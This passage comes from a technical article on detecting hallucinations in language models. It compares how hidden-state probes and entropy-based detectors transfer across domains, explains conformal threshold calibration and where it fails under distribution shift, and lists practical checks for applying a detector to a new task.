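| Entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
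| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark-trained probes keep a useful signal and can serve as a starting point when no labels are available. Internal variance does keep some signal, but entropy, one of its three numbers, does just as well alone. Training on 7,000 benchmark answers therefore added nothing here to a score already available from the model's output. Other features, including a larger set of probabilities from every layer, gave similar or worse results.

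The hidden-state probes did poorly outside their training domain even when they were trained on claims from long texts. In Qwen, the probe trained on biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on new claims from the same set of biographies, 0.65 on the second set of biographies, and 0.62 on average across the eight other domains. So most of the loss came from moving to a different set of biographies, even though the task and topic stayed the same.

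A change in labelling may be partly responsible. For the first set, the judge compared each claim with reference text and marked anything the text didn't fully support as false. For the other domains, it had no reference text. The judge marked 33% of Qwen's claims as true in the first set of biographies and 67% in the second. The people in the first set may also be more obscure. Either way, the 256 labels came from an unusual domain, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the probes that used them.

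The averages combine domains with very different scores. With Qwen, benchmark-trained internal variance scored 0.78 on films but only 0.59 on events. Some of this variation is noise, because false claims were rare in several domains. About 95% of the 637 claims that Gemma made about books were true, which leaves only about 29 false ones to rank.

The detector didn't have to use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. On claims written by Qwen3-8B, internal variance scored 0.69 when measured in the smaller Qwen3-4B and 0.68 when measured in Qwen3-8B itself. The score varied with the model used, and was 0.64 with Gemma.

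Transfer seems easier when the training data also consist of long texts. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on claims from long texts. According to Srey and colleagues, those probes generalised to texts about other entities and to text written by other models. These shifts are milder than going from a one-word trivia answer to a paragraph about a landmark.

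A narrower target might also help. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend looking for specific, well-defined kinds of hallucination, such as those where the model doesn't know the entity in question, instead of trying to build a detector for every kind. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) similarly focus on catching invented entities as the model writes.

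### Choosing a threshold

A system that accepts or rejects answers needs a threshold, and AUROC does not help choose one. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to choose a threshold so that, on average, the system accepts at most a set proportion of wrong answers.

Suppose the limit is 30% and we have 99 wrong answers that played no part in training the probe. We sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the 70th as the threshold. Now a new wrong answer arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 30 places, so the chance of accepting it is 30%. With $n$ wrong answers and a limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The guarantee is

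$$P\bigl(f(h)>\tau \mid y=-1\bigr)\le\alpha$$

where $f(h)$ is the probe's score for a new answer, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $y=-1$ means that the answer is wrong.

This argument works for any probe, even a useless one. A probe that scores answers at random would accept 30% of the wrong answers and about 30% of the right ones. But the argument requires the old and new wrong answers to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new task breaks this assumption. If the probe tends to give higher scores to all answers in the new task, far more than 30% of the wrong ones could exceed the threshold.

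Azizian and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained probes on all but one of their seven datasets, and these probes already ranked answers less well than in-domain probes did. The researchers set a limit of 0.30 on the false-positive rate, the proportion of wrong answers that the detector accepts. They then tried the probe's default threshold, standard conformal calibration, and a version of that calibration designed for several tasks. Recall is the proportion of right answers that the detector accepts. The last three columns apply the average rates to 1,000 answers, 600 right and 400 wrong.

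| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.52 | 312 | 136 | 70% |
| Standard calibration | 0.25 | 0.56 | 336 | 100 | 77% |
| Multi-task calibration | 0.09 | 0.24 | 144 | 36 | 80% |

Without any detector, 60% of the answers would be right, so all three thresholds help. But the multi-task version rejects 456 of the 600 right answers. It rejects 192 more right answers than standard calibration does, and only 64 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

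Standard calibration seems to improve on the default in both respects. For a single ranking, both rates fall as the threshold rises, so moving the threshold can't improve both. The averages can improve together because calibration moves the threshold by different amounts, and possibly in different directions, depending on which dataset the researchers leave out.

The false-positive rate, which averaged 0.25, also varied widely between tasks. At the 80th percentile, it was 0.69 with the default threshold, 0.47 with standard calibration and 0.23 with the multi-task version. So in roughly a fifth of cases, standard calibration accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers, or 188 of the 400 in the example, despite a limit of 30%. A developer with one new task cannot know in advance whether it will be one of these cases.

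Multi-task calibration deals with this by treating the whole task as a random draw and setting a threshold strict enough for most tasks, so it needs a good sample of tasks. Azizian and colleagues had only six tasks for each test and split the answers from each at random into groups of 1,000. Two random halves of a trivia dataset are much more alike than trivia and arithmetic, so the split increases the number of groups but not their variety. The method stayed within the limit in these tests, but seven datasets are too few to show how reliable it would be on users' tasks.

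A threshold can also become less useful when only the error rate changes. Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty responses and 15% of sound ones. If 35% of responses are faulty, 74% of its flags are correct, but if 10% are faulty, only 37% of its flags are correct. *Grounding Probes* reports this kind of decline. With a cut-off of 0.5, its best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on RAGTruth as a whole, but about 0.40 on responses from the two models with error rates near 10%.

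### Checks for a new task

The most useful check is to label a sample of the system's own answers on the new task. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a detector with no ability would usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58, so a score in that range is no evidence that it works. A score well below the range means the ranking has reversed.

The same sample can test the threshold. If the limit is 30% and the detector accepts 40 or more of the 100 wrong answers, the guarantee has almost certainly failed, because a true rate of 30% would produce that result only about 2% of the time.

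A good AUROC can still come from a shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with naive classifiers and simple linear probes, and their results suggest several comparisons:

- Calculate the AUROC separately for each task and each model that writes answers. If the pooled score is much higher than the separate ones, the detector is mostly recognising the group.
- Score the same answers by length, by the type of question and by output probability. A detector that does no better than these isn't worth the trouble of reading hidden states.
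- Negate some statements, or reword them without changing their meaning. The scores should reverse in the first case and stay about the same in the second.
- In long texts, check whether low scores fall on the false claims. A detector can rank whole responses well and still point to the wrong sentence.

Some problems show up without labels. If the detector accepted 55% of answers during calibration and accepts 90% on the new task, either the model is much more accurate on that task or the scores have shifted, and labeling a few dozen answers should be enough to tell which. An unchanged acceptance rate is less informative, because a probe that scores wrong answers above correct ones on the new task could accept the same share as before, most of them wrong.
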